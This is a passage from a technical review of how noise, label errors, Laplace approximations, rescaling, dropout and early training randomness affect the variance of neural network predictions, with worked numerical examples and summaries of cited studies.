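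The assumptions are fairly restrictive. If h is an eigenvalue of the Hessian, dropping ηHCH requires ηh to be well below 2. At ηh = 1 the true variance in that direction is already twice the approximate one, and at ηh = 2 the steps no longer settle. The derivation also covers only plain SGD. A momentum of 0.9, which Arpit uses in his experiments, multiplies the result by about ten when the learning rate is small. The revised theorem assumes that the residuals are small but not zero. An earlier version assumed zero training loss, in which case every example's gradient is zero and SGD stops moving.

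### Noise in the labels

Training converts label errors into weight changes. Suppose w* fits all n training labels, and we then add independent noise ε of variance σ² to the labels and continue training. Let J without an argument be the n × p matrix that stacks the Jacobians at the training inputs. In the tangent approximation, training then minimises ‖Jδw − ε‖².

If the network has more weights than training examples, many δw solve this problem. Arpit picks the shortest. Gradient descent on the linearised model would find that solution if it started at w*, because each step is a linear combination of the rows of J. He cautions that SGD in a real deep network may reach a different solution.

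The singular value decomposition J = USVᵀ gives the solution explicitly. The columns vᵢ of V are perpendicular directions in weight space, each of length 1. The singular value sᵢ says how far the n training predictions move, taken together as one vector, when the weights move one unit along vᵢ. The shortest solution is δw = VS⁻¹Uᵀε, so C = σ²VS⁻²Vᵀ and

local variance under label noise ≈ σ² Σ Bᵢᵢ/sᵢ², with Bᵢᵢ = E[(J(x)vᵢ)²],

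where the average in Bᵢᵢ is over test inputs and the sum covers the directions with sᵢ > 0.

If sᵢ is small, moving the weights along vᵢ barely changes the training predictions, so fitting the noise takes a large weight change. Bᵢᵢ measures how much the same movement changes the test predictions. Label noise therefore affects test predictions most along directions where a weight change has little effect on the training predictions but a large effect on the test predictions.

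The earlier example shows how the effect of label noise differs from that of rounding. Suppose there are two training examples, with s₁² = 8, s₂² = 0.02, B₁₁ = 4 and B₂₂ = 0.01. The two terms are 4/8 and 0.01/0.02, so each direction contributes half of the local variance under label noise, which totals σ². Under rounding noise, the first direction contributes 99.75%. If the test inputs are four times as sensitive in the second direction, so B₂₂ = 0.04, the local variance under label noise rises from σ² to 2.5σ². The trace of H_eff, which determines the effect of rounding, rises only from 4.01 to 4.04.

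Arpit checked the formula on ReLU networks with three layers, trained on 1,000 examples of a linear function of 20 inputs. (ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) For each of six widths from 128 to 1,600, he computed all the singular values, added noise to the labels and retrained from w* 50 times. The variance of the test predictions followed the formula at noise levels of 0.01 and 0.1. For image networks, the singular values differ too widely for him to solve the equations numerically, so he estimated the variance by retraining briefly.

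He presents the formula as the first of its kind for deep networks of finite width, but Malmström and colleagues had already derived essentially the same C. Theirs is σ²/n times the pseudoinverse of the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x), which equals σ²VS⁻²Vᵀ when the average is taken over the training data. They justify it differently, by letting the number of examples grow while the network stays fixed. They also cover the usual case in which no setting of the weights reproduces the true function. C then becomes M⁻¹QM⁻¹/n, where M is the Hessian of the expected loss and Q measures how much the gradient varies between examples. In that case the predictions also have a systematic error, which no choice of C describes and which does not shrink as the data grow.

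### A covariance from Bayesian statistics

C can also describe uncertainty instead of a physical disturbance. In Bayesian statistics one starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the training data to get a posterior distribution, which says how plausible each setting of the weights is. The exact posterior of a neural network is far too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it by a Gaussian centred on w*, with a covariance that depends on the curvature there. For squared error with label noise of variance σ² it is

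C = (JᵀJ/σ² + αI)⁻¹,

where α is the prior precision, the reciprocal of the prior variance of each weight. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, give the general form, in which the matrix JᵀJ/σ² becomes the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix and also covers other losses.

Along vᵢ the Laplace variance is σ²/(sᵢ² + ασ²), which is small where the curvature is high and large where it is low, as *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also points out. When α is very small, the Laplace variance is almost the same as the label-noise variance σ²/sᵢ² in every direction that the training data constrain. In the remaining directions, label noise produces no movement, but the Laplace variance is 1/α. A test input that depends on such a direction gets a large Laplace variance, as it should if the training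 data provide no information about it, but label noise would not move its prediction.

The result also depends on the scale of C. In the standard version, the variance along each constrained direction shrinks as the training set grows. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, compared this with a version based on the mean loss, where the variance does not shrink in this way. They fitted a network with 2,701 weights to 50 noisy points from a wavy curve. They kept only the directions of highest curvature, adding more until their 90% intervals contained at least 90% of some held-out points. The mean-loss version needed 2 directions and the standard version needed 31. On a data set of concrete strengths, with about a million weights, the mean-loss version needed 3, while the standard version covered only about 60% of the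 held-out points even with 50. Part of the success comes from calibration rather than curvature, because they chose the number of directions by checking coverage on held-out data.

### Where the formula breaks down

The tangent approximation is accurate only for small weight changes δw. The next term in the expansion of the prediction is ½δwᵀKδw, where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. If δw is noise with mean zero and covariance C, this term averages ½Tr(KC), so the noise can still shift the mean prediction.

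The model f = w²x from the first section shows the size of the effect. At w* = 1 and x = 1 the Jacobian is 2, so for noise with standard deviation 0.1 the formula gives 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, slightly less than the exact value of 0.0403 from that section. The shift in the mean prediction from 1 to 1.01 accounts for 0.0001 of the difference. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 4 and the exact value is 7. If training had ended at w* = 0, the formula would give 0 for any amount of noise.

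Curvature has a larger effect on the test error. Arpit splits the expected squared error of the disturbed model into the local variance and the squared error of the undisturbed one. A curved model adds another term, (f − y)Tr(KC), which grows with the noise at the same rate as the local variance. If the right answer in the example above is 0, noise of standard deviation 0.1 raises the expected squared error by about 0.06 instead of 0.04. The extra term is negligible where the model is accurate, but where the model is wrong it can raise or lower the error, depending on the sign of the curvature.

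When the noise has a nonzero mean, Tr(H_eff C) still approximates the mean squared change, provided that C is the average of δwδwᵀ, but the mean squared change is no longer a variance. Pruning is an example, because it changes each removed weight by a fixed amount, setting it to zero.

In another set of synthetic experiments, Arpit tests whether the tangent approximation is accurate enough. He moves the weights one hundredth of the way towards those of the disturbed network, multiplies the resulting change in the predictions by 100, and compares this with the full change. He discards any run in which the relative squared difference exceeds 0.001, so the results provide little evidence about larger disturbances.

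Laplace noise is often too large for the approximation. Roy and colleagues use the term sampled Laplace for drawing weights from the Laplace Gaussian and running the actual network with them, and many of the resulting networks fit even the training data badly. Linearised Laplace avoids this problem by using weights from the same Gaussian in the tangent model. According to *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023), MacKay proposed the tangent model as a remedy in 1992.

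It seems odd that a further approximation improves the result. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the weight directions that leave the training predictions unchanged to first order, along which the Laplace variance is 1/α. Moving along these directions never affects the fit in the tangent model, but it does in the real network. For example, f = w₁ReLU(w₂x) with both weights equal to 1 has Jacobian (1, 1) at x = 1, so raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged to first order. But going to w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5 lowers the actual prediction from 1 to 0.75. They also found that sampled Laplace fits better when there are more training data for the same number of weights, which supports their explanation because more data leave fewer such directions.

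Edeling and Coveney saw the same contrast when they raised the number of training points on the wavy curve to 1,000. With the standard scaling, sampled networks gave a visibly worse mean prediction and wide intervals. The linearised version stayed centred on the trained network's prediction, with much narrower intervals, but the nominal 95% intervals contained only about 40% of the held-out points. The trace formula describes the linearised version, so it can miss much of the effect of actually adding Laplace noise to the weights.

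### The same function with different weights

A more basic objection is that local variance might depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised it in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* against the popular idea that networks generalise well when they lie in flat regions of the loss. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number *a* multiplies its output by *a*, so one can multiply all the weights going into the unit by *a* and divide all the weights coming out by *a* without changing the function. This does change the Hessian. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and therefore its trace, is as large as one likes. In deeper networks one can often make many eigenvalues large at once.

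Rescaling the weights of the model f = w₁ReLU(w₂x) can change its local variance without changing its predictions. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give the same prediction at every input. At x = 1, where both predict 1, the Jacobian with respect to the weights is (1, 1) for the first pair and (10, 0.1) for the second. Independent noise of variance 0.01 in each weight gives a local variance of 0.02 for the first pair and 1.0001 for the second, about 50 times as much.

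Now rescale the noise along with the weights. The change in w₁ becomes ten times smaller and the change in w₂ ten times larger, so C becomes diag(0.0001, 1). The local variance of the second version is then 100 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.02, as in the first. This holds in general. If the new weights are Dw, where D is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors, the Jacobian becomes JD⁻¹ and the covariance becomes DCD. Multiplying out,

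(JD⁻¹)(DCD)(JD⁻¹)ᵀ = JCJᵀ.

In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) use this argument for the Laplace covariance, but it works for any C.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, make the same point about flatness. Any measure of flatness assumes a way of measuring distance in weight space, which they represent by a matrix G. People usually take G to be the identity, leave it out of the formula, and then forget to transform it when they change coordinates. If they do transform it, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H do not change. C transforms the same way as G⁻¹, so it takes the place of G⁻¹ in the trace formula. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) likewise objects that Dinh and colleagues compared flatness in one shared space, when each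 measure belongs to its own coordinates.

This answers the objection when the two versions are one network in different coordinates, but not when they are two networks that someone could store on the same chip. Kristiadi and colleagues leave that case for later work. There, whether C changes with the weights depends on the source of the noise. Rounding to a fixed step gives the same C for both versions, so the network with weights (0.1, 10) really is more fragile. Errors proportional to the size of each weight rescale automatically. In the example, a 10% error in every weight gives a local variance of 0.02 in both versions. Floating-point rounding behaves in much the same way, because its step grows with the size of the number. Stevenson and colleagues stated their 1990 results in terms of percentage errors, so this kind of rescaling does not affect those results.

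Arpit replies to Dinh and colleagues that real noise, such as SGD jitter or limited precision, keeps the weights from resting exactly at w*, so predictions vary more at a sharp minimum. This is right for noise that does not rescale with the weights. With plain SGD on a single example at x = 1, the first version of the model tolerates learning rates up to 1 and the second only up to about 0.02. But the original objection was about generalisation, not robustness to noise. The two versions make identical predictions until their weights are disturbed, so they generalise equally well despite their different sharpness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

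Variance from label noise lies between these cases. Rescaling the weights does not change which training predictions the linearised model can produce, so the variance on the training inputs stays the same. The variance on other inputs can change if the network is overparameterised, because the shortest weight change that produces given training predictions before rescaling generally does not correspond to the shortest one after rescaling.

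The standard Laplace covariance has a similar weakness because its prior term αI does not transform correctly, although its curvature term JᵀJ does. Practitioners often choose α by maximising the marginal likelihood, an estimate of how probable the training data are under the whole model. Pal and Rai derive a formula for the resulting α in a two-weight model like the one above. With one training example at x = 1 and noise variance 1, the formula gives α = 0.41 for the weights (1, 1) and α = 0.01 for (0.1, 10). The prediction variance at x = 1 is then 0.83 for (1, 1) and 1.00 for (0.1, 10), although both pairs of weights give the same function.

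Pal and Rai rescale every network to a standard form before fitting the approximation, by fixing the balance between the weights going into each unit and those coming out. All equivalent versions of a network then get the same variance. The standard form is still a convention. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and they choose this parameter, too, by maximising the marginal likelihood.

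## When the two variances agree and how they add

If an engineer trains a network and then rounds its weights, the network's prediction depends on both the training run and the rounding. Each adds its own term to the expected error, but "bias" means different things in the local and global decompositions, so one cannot simply combine them.

### One identity for both variances

Arpit uses "bias" to mean the error of the undisturbed model w*, whereas in the global decomposition bias is the error of the mean prediction f̄. The global decomposition therefore counts the distance between one run and f̄ as variance, while the local one counts it as part of the bias.

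To put both variances into one formula, let f be the prediction of one trained solution and f̃ its prediction after we add noise δw to the weights. With g again the mean label,

y − f̃ = (y − g) + (g − f̄) + (f̄ − f) + (f − f̃).

The first three differences come from the global decomposition. The fourth is approximately −J(x)δw. If the noise has mean zero for every trained solution, this difference averages to zero for every solution too, so its cross terms with the other three vanish. This leaves

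E(y − f̃)² ≈ noise + squared bias + global variance + E[local variance],

where the last expectation is over training runs. C can differ from run to run. If the network curves noticeably over the range of the noise, the sum also includes the curvature term (f − y)Tr(KC) from the previous section, averaged over runs.

For example, let the target be 1.0, with no label noise, and let training return one of two solutions equally often.

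| | Run A | Run B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Squared error before the disturbance | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Local variance | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Expected squared error after it | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The mean prediction misses the target by 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01. Each run is 0.3 from the mean, so the global variance is 0.09. Adding the mean local variance of 0.04 gives 0.14, the average error of the two disturbed models. In Arpit's decomposition, the squared biases are 0.04 and 0.16, and their average of 0.10 equals the global squared bias plus the global variance. Someone who has only run A can measure its error of 0.04 but not how much of it other runs share.

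The identity applies to noise added after training, such as rounding. SGD jitter at the end of training is already part of the run randomness O, so a global variance measured by retraining includes it. In the one-weight model of the first section, the scatter around the two solutions contributed 0.01 to a global variance of 1.01. Rounding errors of the same size would raise the total to 1.02. But if the scatter is SGD jitter, adding its local variance to the 1.01 would count it twice.

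### An exact match in linear regression

If a model is linear in its weights, J(x) is the same at every trained solution. The global variance at x is exactly J(x)Cov(w*)J(x)ᵀ, where Cov(w*) is the covariance of the trained solutions over runs. If the noise has mean zero, the local variance is exactly J(x)CJ(x)ᵀ. The two variances are equal whenever C = Cov(w*).

Label noise in linear regression meets this condition. The n training inputs are the rows of a matrix X with d columns, one per feature. The rows are linearly independent, so d is at least n. The labels are y = Xθ + ε, where θ is the vector of true weights and the noise ε has variance σ². We keep X fixed and redraw only ε.

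1. The shortest weight vector that fits the labels is w* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.
2. The noise therefore moves the solution by δw = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. This is true whether we train from zero on the noisy labels or start at the noise-free solution and make the shortest change that fits them.
3. The covariance of δw is σ²Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X, which is both C and Cov(w*).
4. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that E[xxᵀ] is the identity, H_eff is also the identity and both variances equal the trace of this covariance. Moving the last X to the front inside the trace gives

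local variance = global variance = σ² Tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹).

How this trace changes as the model grows matters for double descent.

Suppose the training inputs are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so XXᵀ = diag(4, 1), and σ² = 0.04. The fitted weights are half the first label, the second label, and zero. Their variances are 0.01, 0.04 and 0, so the local and global variances are both 0.05.

Arpit also assumes that θ lies in the span of the training inputs, so the noise-free fit recovers the true weights. The variances are equal even without this assumption. The fit is then biased, but the label noise still moves the solution by the same δw.

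Other disturbances of the same model give different local variances. Rounding its three weights with a step of 0.1, for example, gives 3 × 0.1²/12 = 0.0025. Even for label noise, whether the two variances match depends on how one refits the model. In his experiments, Arpit penalises the noisy models for moving away from w*. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖δw‖² added to half the squared error, each direction contributes σ²sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ)² instead of σ²/sᵢ². For λ = 1, the local variance in the example falls to 0.0164, while full retraining without the penalty still gives 0.05.

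The equality also assumes that the weights start at zero, so it leaves out any variance from random starting weights. In the linear model of Neal and colleagues, a random start added variance outside the span of the training inputs. In the example, the third weight lies outside this span, so it keeps its starting variance. If that variance is 0.25, the global variance over labels and seeds is 0.30, and the label-noise calculation captures only 0.05 of it.

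Setting C instead to the Laplace covariance with prior precision α = 4 captures nearly all of it. The third weight then has a variance of 1/4, the same as at initialisation, and the other two have variances of 0.0096 and 0.0345, for a total of 0.294. In a linear model, Laplace noise can therefore stand in for retraining if the prior matches the distribution of the starting weights and the label noise is small.

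Redrawing the inputs has a larger effect because it changes which weights the data determine. Suppose θ = (1, 1, 1), there is no label noise, and each training sample has two examples that cover two randomly chosen features out of the three. Training from zero sets the two covered weights to 1 and leaves the other at 0. Each weight is therefore 1 in two thirds of the runs, with variance 2/9, and the global variance for whitened test inputs is 2/3. The local variance under label noise is zero at every solution. Arpit's assumption about θ rules this case out for one fixed X, but it generally cannot hold for every possible sample when there are more features than examples.

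### Wide networks as linear models

Very wide neural networks can train almost as if they were linear in their weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate keeps a wide network close to its tangent approximation at initialisation. In this "lazy regime", each weight needs to move only a little because small changes across many weights combine to fit the labels.

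The linear-regression argument then carries over, with rows of the Jacobian in place of the inputs. Let J contain the Jacobians at the n training inputs, f₀(x) the initial output at x, and f₀ the vector of initial outputs at the training inputs. Gradient descent on squared error makes the shortest weight change that fits the labels, Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(y − f₀). The trained prediction is

f(x) = Qy + [f₀(x) − Qf₀], with Q = J(x)Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹.

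The matrix JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the dot product of the output's gradients at two training inputs, so it measures how much fitting one example changes the prediction for the other. Q depends on the initialisation and the inputs but not on the labels.

Suppose we keep the initialisation and retrain with new label noise ε. The prediction changes by Qε, which has variance σ²QQᵀ. The local calculation at w* gives the same value, because in the lazy regime the Jacobian there is nearly the same as at the start. If we redraw the initialisation as well, the law of total variance gives

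global variance = E[σ²QQᵀ] + Var(f with noise-free labels),

where both the expectation and the variance are over initialisations. The first term is the mean local variance under label noise. The second is the variation between seeds, which the label-noise calculation leaves out.

Infinite width does not remove this second term. Q becomes the same for every initialisation, but the initial outputs remain random, with a Gaussian distribution. If k is their covariance, Lee and colleagues' result for the variance over initialisations is

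k(x, x) − 2Qk(X, x) + Qk(X, X)Qᵀ.

This variance is zero at the training inputs, because every run fits the training labels, and generally positive elsewhere. If only the output layer trains, it equals the variance of a Bayesian posterior, which extends the match with Laplace noise to infinitely wide networks. When all layers train, it generally does not correspond to any posterior.

This result is compatible with Neal and colleagues' theorem that the variance from initialisation vanishes as the number of weights N grows, because the theorem holds only if the sensitivity of the prediction to the weights grows more slowly than √N. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivatives with respect to the output weights are the activations of the hidden units. Common initialisations keep a typical activation about the same size as the layer widens, so the length of this vector of derivatives grows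 like √N, which is too fast for the theorem to apply. The drop in optimisation variance in Neal and colleagues' experiments is also compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, since the variance can fall with width and level off above zero.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) shows where the starting function persists by considering a test input on the line between two nearby training inputs. The trained prediction there includes the gap between the network's initial output and a straight line joining its initial outputs at the two training inputs. A deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear activations, has no such gap, and its prediction on this line depends only on the labels.

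One can also remove the starting function by training the difference f(x; w) − f(x; w₀), where w₀ are the starting weights, as some theorists do. Every run then starts from an output of zero. At infinite width, all runs with the same data give the same prediction, and the local variance under label noise equals the global variance over labels and seeds together.

How well this describes real networks depends on how much the tangent kernel changes during training. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images and found that the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identified conditions under which wide networks stay in the lazy regime with classification losses, for which the closed form above does not apply. But *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*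 (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. They learn features, meaning that their internal representations and tangent kernel adapt to the task.

An example from particle physics shows how this affects the calculation. In *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025) studied small networks that physicists use to infer how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. In the full procedure, each network in an ensemble gets its own initialisation and its own random draw of the measurement errors, while the inputs stay fixed. The setup is the same as in the linear-regression example, with random starting weights.

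The tangent kernel changed substantially early in training and then settled. After that, the output closely followed a linear formula with one term for the current function and one, VY, for the measurements Y. On synthetic data, networks trained on the same labels came to agree at the measured points, while networks whose labels had separately drawn errors kept some variance there, as the linear theory predicts. In one version of the network, most of the uncertainty in a region without data came from the starting function.

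However, V remained correlated with Y throughout training, whereas in a fully lazy network V would not depend on the labels. The kernel had adapted to the labels before it settled, so a calculation around the settled network describes the rest of that run but not the effect of redrawing the measurements before training starts.

### What finite width adds

At finite width, Q also varies between initialisations. In *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) separated the effect of this variation from the effect of the starting function, for networks trained on the same labels. As width grows, the variance from the starting function approaches its infinite-width value, while the terms that involve kernel noise shrink in proportion to 1/width. They observed this scaling in ensembles of 100 linearised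 networks on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The variance of the linearised prediction is infinite at any finite width, because in rare cases the random kernel is nearly singular. Kobayashi and colleagues use an approximation that smooths over these cases, which a practical ensemble of wide networks is very unlikely to contain. They also argue that the effects of nonlinear training do not outweigh the kernel terms in networks with one hidden layer. For this, they assume that the kernel changes by only about 1/width during training, but the proven bound is 1/√width.

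Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, followed the variance through training. For the lazy regime they subtract the starting function, which leaves the kernel as the only source of variation between seeds. With a single training example, the kernel is one number K and the remaining error after time t is ye^(−Kt). If K has mean λ and a small variance κ/N across networks of width N, the variance of the error is approximately

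(κ/N)y²t²e^(−2λt).

The variance of the prediction at the training input rises until t = 1/λ, then falls to zero as every network fits the example. The prediction at a test input converges to yK*/K, where K* is the kernel between the test and training inputs. This ratio differs between networks, so the variance at the test input does not fall to zero.

Feature learning reduced this remaining variance. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256 on one example and found that the variance at a test point grew during training but ended lower when feature learning was stronger. But in a simplified two-layer model, the variance of the training predictions grew in proportion to the number of training examples divided by the width. Their approximation broke down as the number of examples approached the width.

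They also trained eight convolutional networks per width on CIFAR-10. The wider networks varied more at equal training times because they learned faster, but consistently varied less at equal training accuracy of the averaged networks. Which width has the higher global variance can therefore depend on when training stops.

With feature learning, local and global variance also stop matching under label noise, even when the initialisation stays fixed. New labels change the features as well as the fit, so they change the Jacobian that the local calculation holds constant. Runs may even end in separate basins, which a calculation around one solution cannot account for.

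Later work has made the finite-width calculations more explicit. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) studies how kernel fluctuations contribute to the prediction error when the hidden layers are fixed at random values and only the output layer is trained. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Descours, Guillin and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that learn features. These networks are trained with SGD that uses each example only once, so the variation comes from both the initial weights and the data.

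Descours and colleagues proved that in the limit of large width the prediction has Gaussian fluctuations with a variance proportional to 1/width, and derived a formula for that variance. Evaluating the formula involves solving an equation backwards along the average path of training to find how much a disturbance at each moment affects the final prediction, then adding up the effects of the random start and of the noise at every step. This gives a global variance without training an ensemble, but it requires the whole training path, whereas the local calculation uses only the end point. So far they have tested it on a regression problem with one input, using one very wide network to approximate the average path. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

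### Dropout in training and at inference

For dropout, which can add to both variances, the local one is easy to compute in a linear layer f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ. A mask keeps each term with probability q and multiplies the kept terms by 1/q, so that the mean stays the same. If we apply random masks to the finished model, the effective weight change δwⱼ is −wⱼ when the mask drops the term and wⱼ(1 − q)/q when it keeps it. This gives C = ((1 − q)/q) diag(wⱼ²), and

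local variance at x = ((1 − q)/q) Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The formula is exact for changes of any size because the layer is linear. The variance depends on how the prediction is divided among its terms. With q = 0.5, a prediction of 2 has a local variance of 2 if it is the sum of two equal terms, but only 0.02 if it is the sum of 200 equal terms. In a deep network, masks pass through nonlinear units and their effects are often too large for the tangent approximation, so it is safer to run the network with many masks and measure the variance.

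During training, the masks change the loss that the network minimises. Averaging the squared error on one example over the masks gives

(y − f(x))² + ((1 − q)/q) Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The second term is the local variance at the training input. Training with dropout therefore penalises solutions that inference masks would disturb strongly.

The two effects can differ greatly, as in the two-weight model f = w₁x + w₂, trained on x = 1 with label 1. Without dropout, its global variance at x = 3 was 0.5. With masks on both terms and q = 0.5, the average loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂², which has a unique minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 1/3. With a small learning rate and enough training, every run ends close to this point, wherever it started. Dropout also biases the prediction at the training input, which is now 2/3 instead of 1.

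Because each training step uses a new mask, the weights keep fluctuating around the minimum. If we train on half the squared error with a small learning rate η, then by the equation for SGD noise from the previous section, the weights fluctuate independently, each with variance η/18. The global variance at x = 3 is then (3² + 1²)η/18, or about 0.0056 for η = 0.01. If we switch the masks on again at inference, the local variance at x = 3 is (3² + 1²)/9, or about 1.11. The two variances add up to about 1.12.

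In this model, dropout during training removes almost all of the variance between runs, while dropout at inference adds about 200 times the variance that remains. In a deep network, dropout masks early in training can also increase the variance between runs by sending them towards different solutions.

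## How early randomness leads to different solutions

The Jacobian and curvature of a trained network describe how small changes to its final weights affect it. They do not describe how training would have responded to a small change made earlier, and that response often causes separate runs to end far apart.

Suppose a model has one weight w, predicts w at the input of interest, and trains on the loss (w² − 1)²/4. The loss has minima at +1 and −1, the two solutions of the one-weight example in the first section. With a small learning rate, gradient descent changes w at a rate proportional to w − w³. A run that starts at 0.001 ends at +1 and one that starts at −0.001 ends at −1, so training turns an initial difference of 0.002 into a final difference of 2. Changing the weight by 0.002 after training changes the prediction by only 0.002.

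The second derivative of the loss, 3w² − 1, explains the contrast. It is about −1 near w = 0, where nearby runs move apart, and 2 at both solutions, where they move together. A calculation at w = +1 uses only the value 2, which would be the same without the other minimum. The change needed to send a run to the other solution grows during training, from just over 0.001 at the start to 0.5 when w reaches 0.5 and 1 at the end.

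When a network is trained with plain SGD on a fixed sequence of batches, a small change δ to the weights at step t becomes approximately Mδ by the end of training. Here M is the product of the matrices I − ηH over the remaining steps, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the batch loss at each step. If δ has covariance C, the variance of the final prediction is approximately JMCMᵀJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the final weights w*. For a change to the finished model, M is the identity, so this is the local variance. For an earlier change, M depends on the Hessians along the rest of the training path, which w* does not determine. The approximation fails once the runs with and without the change are far apart.

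### From retraining to perturbing the finished model

Retraining a model and perturbing the finished one differ in when runs begin to diverge, which is at the start for retraining and at the end for perturbation. For a fixed training sample, let V(t) be the average variance of the final prediction when runs share everything up to step t and draw their own randomness afterwards. If the runs share nothing, V is the optimisation variance. By the law of total variance, V(t) cannot increase with t, because a longer shared history leaves less randomness. At the last step V(t) is zero, and only perturbing the finished weights can still change the prediction.

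We can estimate V(t) by copying a partly trained network, finishing training the copies separately and comparing their predictions. The expected squared difference between two copies' predictions is 2V(t). For a classifier, we can write the predicted class as a list with a 1 for that class and 0 elsewhere. Two different classes are then a squared distance of 2 apart, so V(t) is the fraction of inputs on which the copies disagree.

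### Branching experiments

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied networks in this way but asked a different question, whether the copies end in the same basin. A basin is a low-loss region whose points can be joined by straight lines without the loss rising. The test is the loss barrier,

max over α of L(αw_A + (1 − α)w_B) − αL(w_A) − (1 − α)L(w_B),

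where w_A and w_B are the two trained solutions and α runs from 0 to 1. In the one-weight example the halfway point is w = 0, where the loss is 0.25, so the barrier is 0.25.

Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained each further with a different data order and different augmentations. They called the network stable if the barrier, the rise in classification error along the straight line between the copies' weights, was less than 2 percentage points. When they made the copies at initialisation, only a small network for MNIST was stable. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became stable after 3% of training, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image data set, after 20%.

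Copies that branch later also have less time to separate. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for the full length from each branching point, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers for ResNet-20 and another CIFAR-10 network were indistinguishable from those measured without the extra training.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) also compared the copies' predictions. In ResNet-20, the barrier fell to nearly zero when the copies branched after two or three passes through the data. The copies still disagreed on some test images, but less than networks in different basins do, and later branching reduced the disagreement. The tangent kernel changed rapidly during these first few passes and more slowly afterwards. Switching to linearised training 15% to 45% of the way through matched the accuracy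 of full training, so a linear calculation becomes more useful after this early phase.

Later work confirms that networks in a shared basin can still make different predictions. *Flat oceans* (2026) trained pairs of small MNIST networks from shared checkpoints. For most pairs, the loss stayed low on the line between the two networks, but their outputs on test images varied more visibly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that two networks with no loss barrier between them may still compute their answers by different mechanisms.

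The spread in accuracy also falls much more slowly than the barrier. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and introduced randomness only after a chosen number of them. Accuracy varied almost as much when the randomness began after 50 epochs as when it was present from the start. Statistics may partly explain this. If errors on different images are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is proportional to the square root of the disagreement between runs, so halving the disagreement lowers the standard deviation by only 29%.

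### How small a difference is enough

The copies in the branching experiments received different noise at every step after they separated, so those experiments could not show how small a difference is enough to lead to different solutions. Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent and kept everything else the same. The resulting networks' predictions differed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. The same change to a linear model altered no test predictions, but adding one hidden layer produced the instability.

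Jordan replicated this by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. The later he made the change, the less the changed and unchanged networks disagreed.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, varied both the size and the timing of such a change:

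1. Start with random weights or a pretrained network.
2. Train to step t.
3. Make two copies and add a perturbation of relative size σ to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, augmentations and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how far apart they end.

Without a perturbation the copies stay exactly identical, so the perturbation causes any difference at the end.

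They used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation follows the gradient on one extra random batch, so it points in a direction that training might well have taken. A Gaussian perturbation consists of random numbers drawn from the distribution used to initialise the network. They rescaled both so that σ = 0.01 means a change of about 1% of the size of the initial weights. They mainly measured the barrier in training cross-entropy, evaluated at 11 points on the line between the two solutions.

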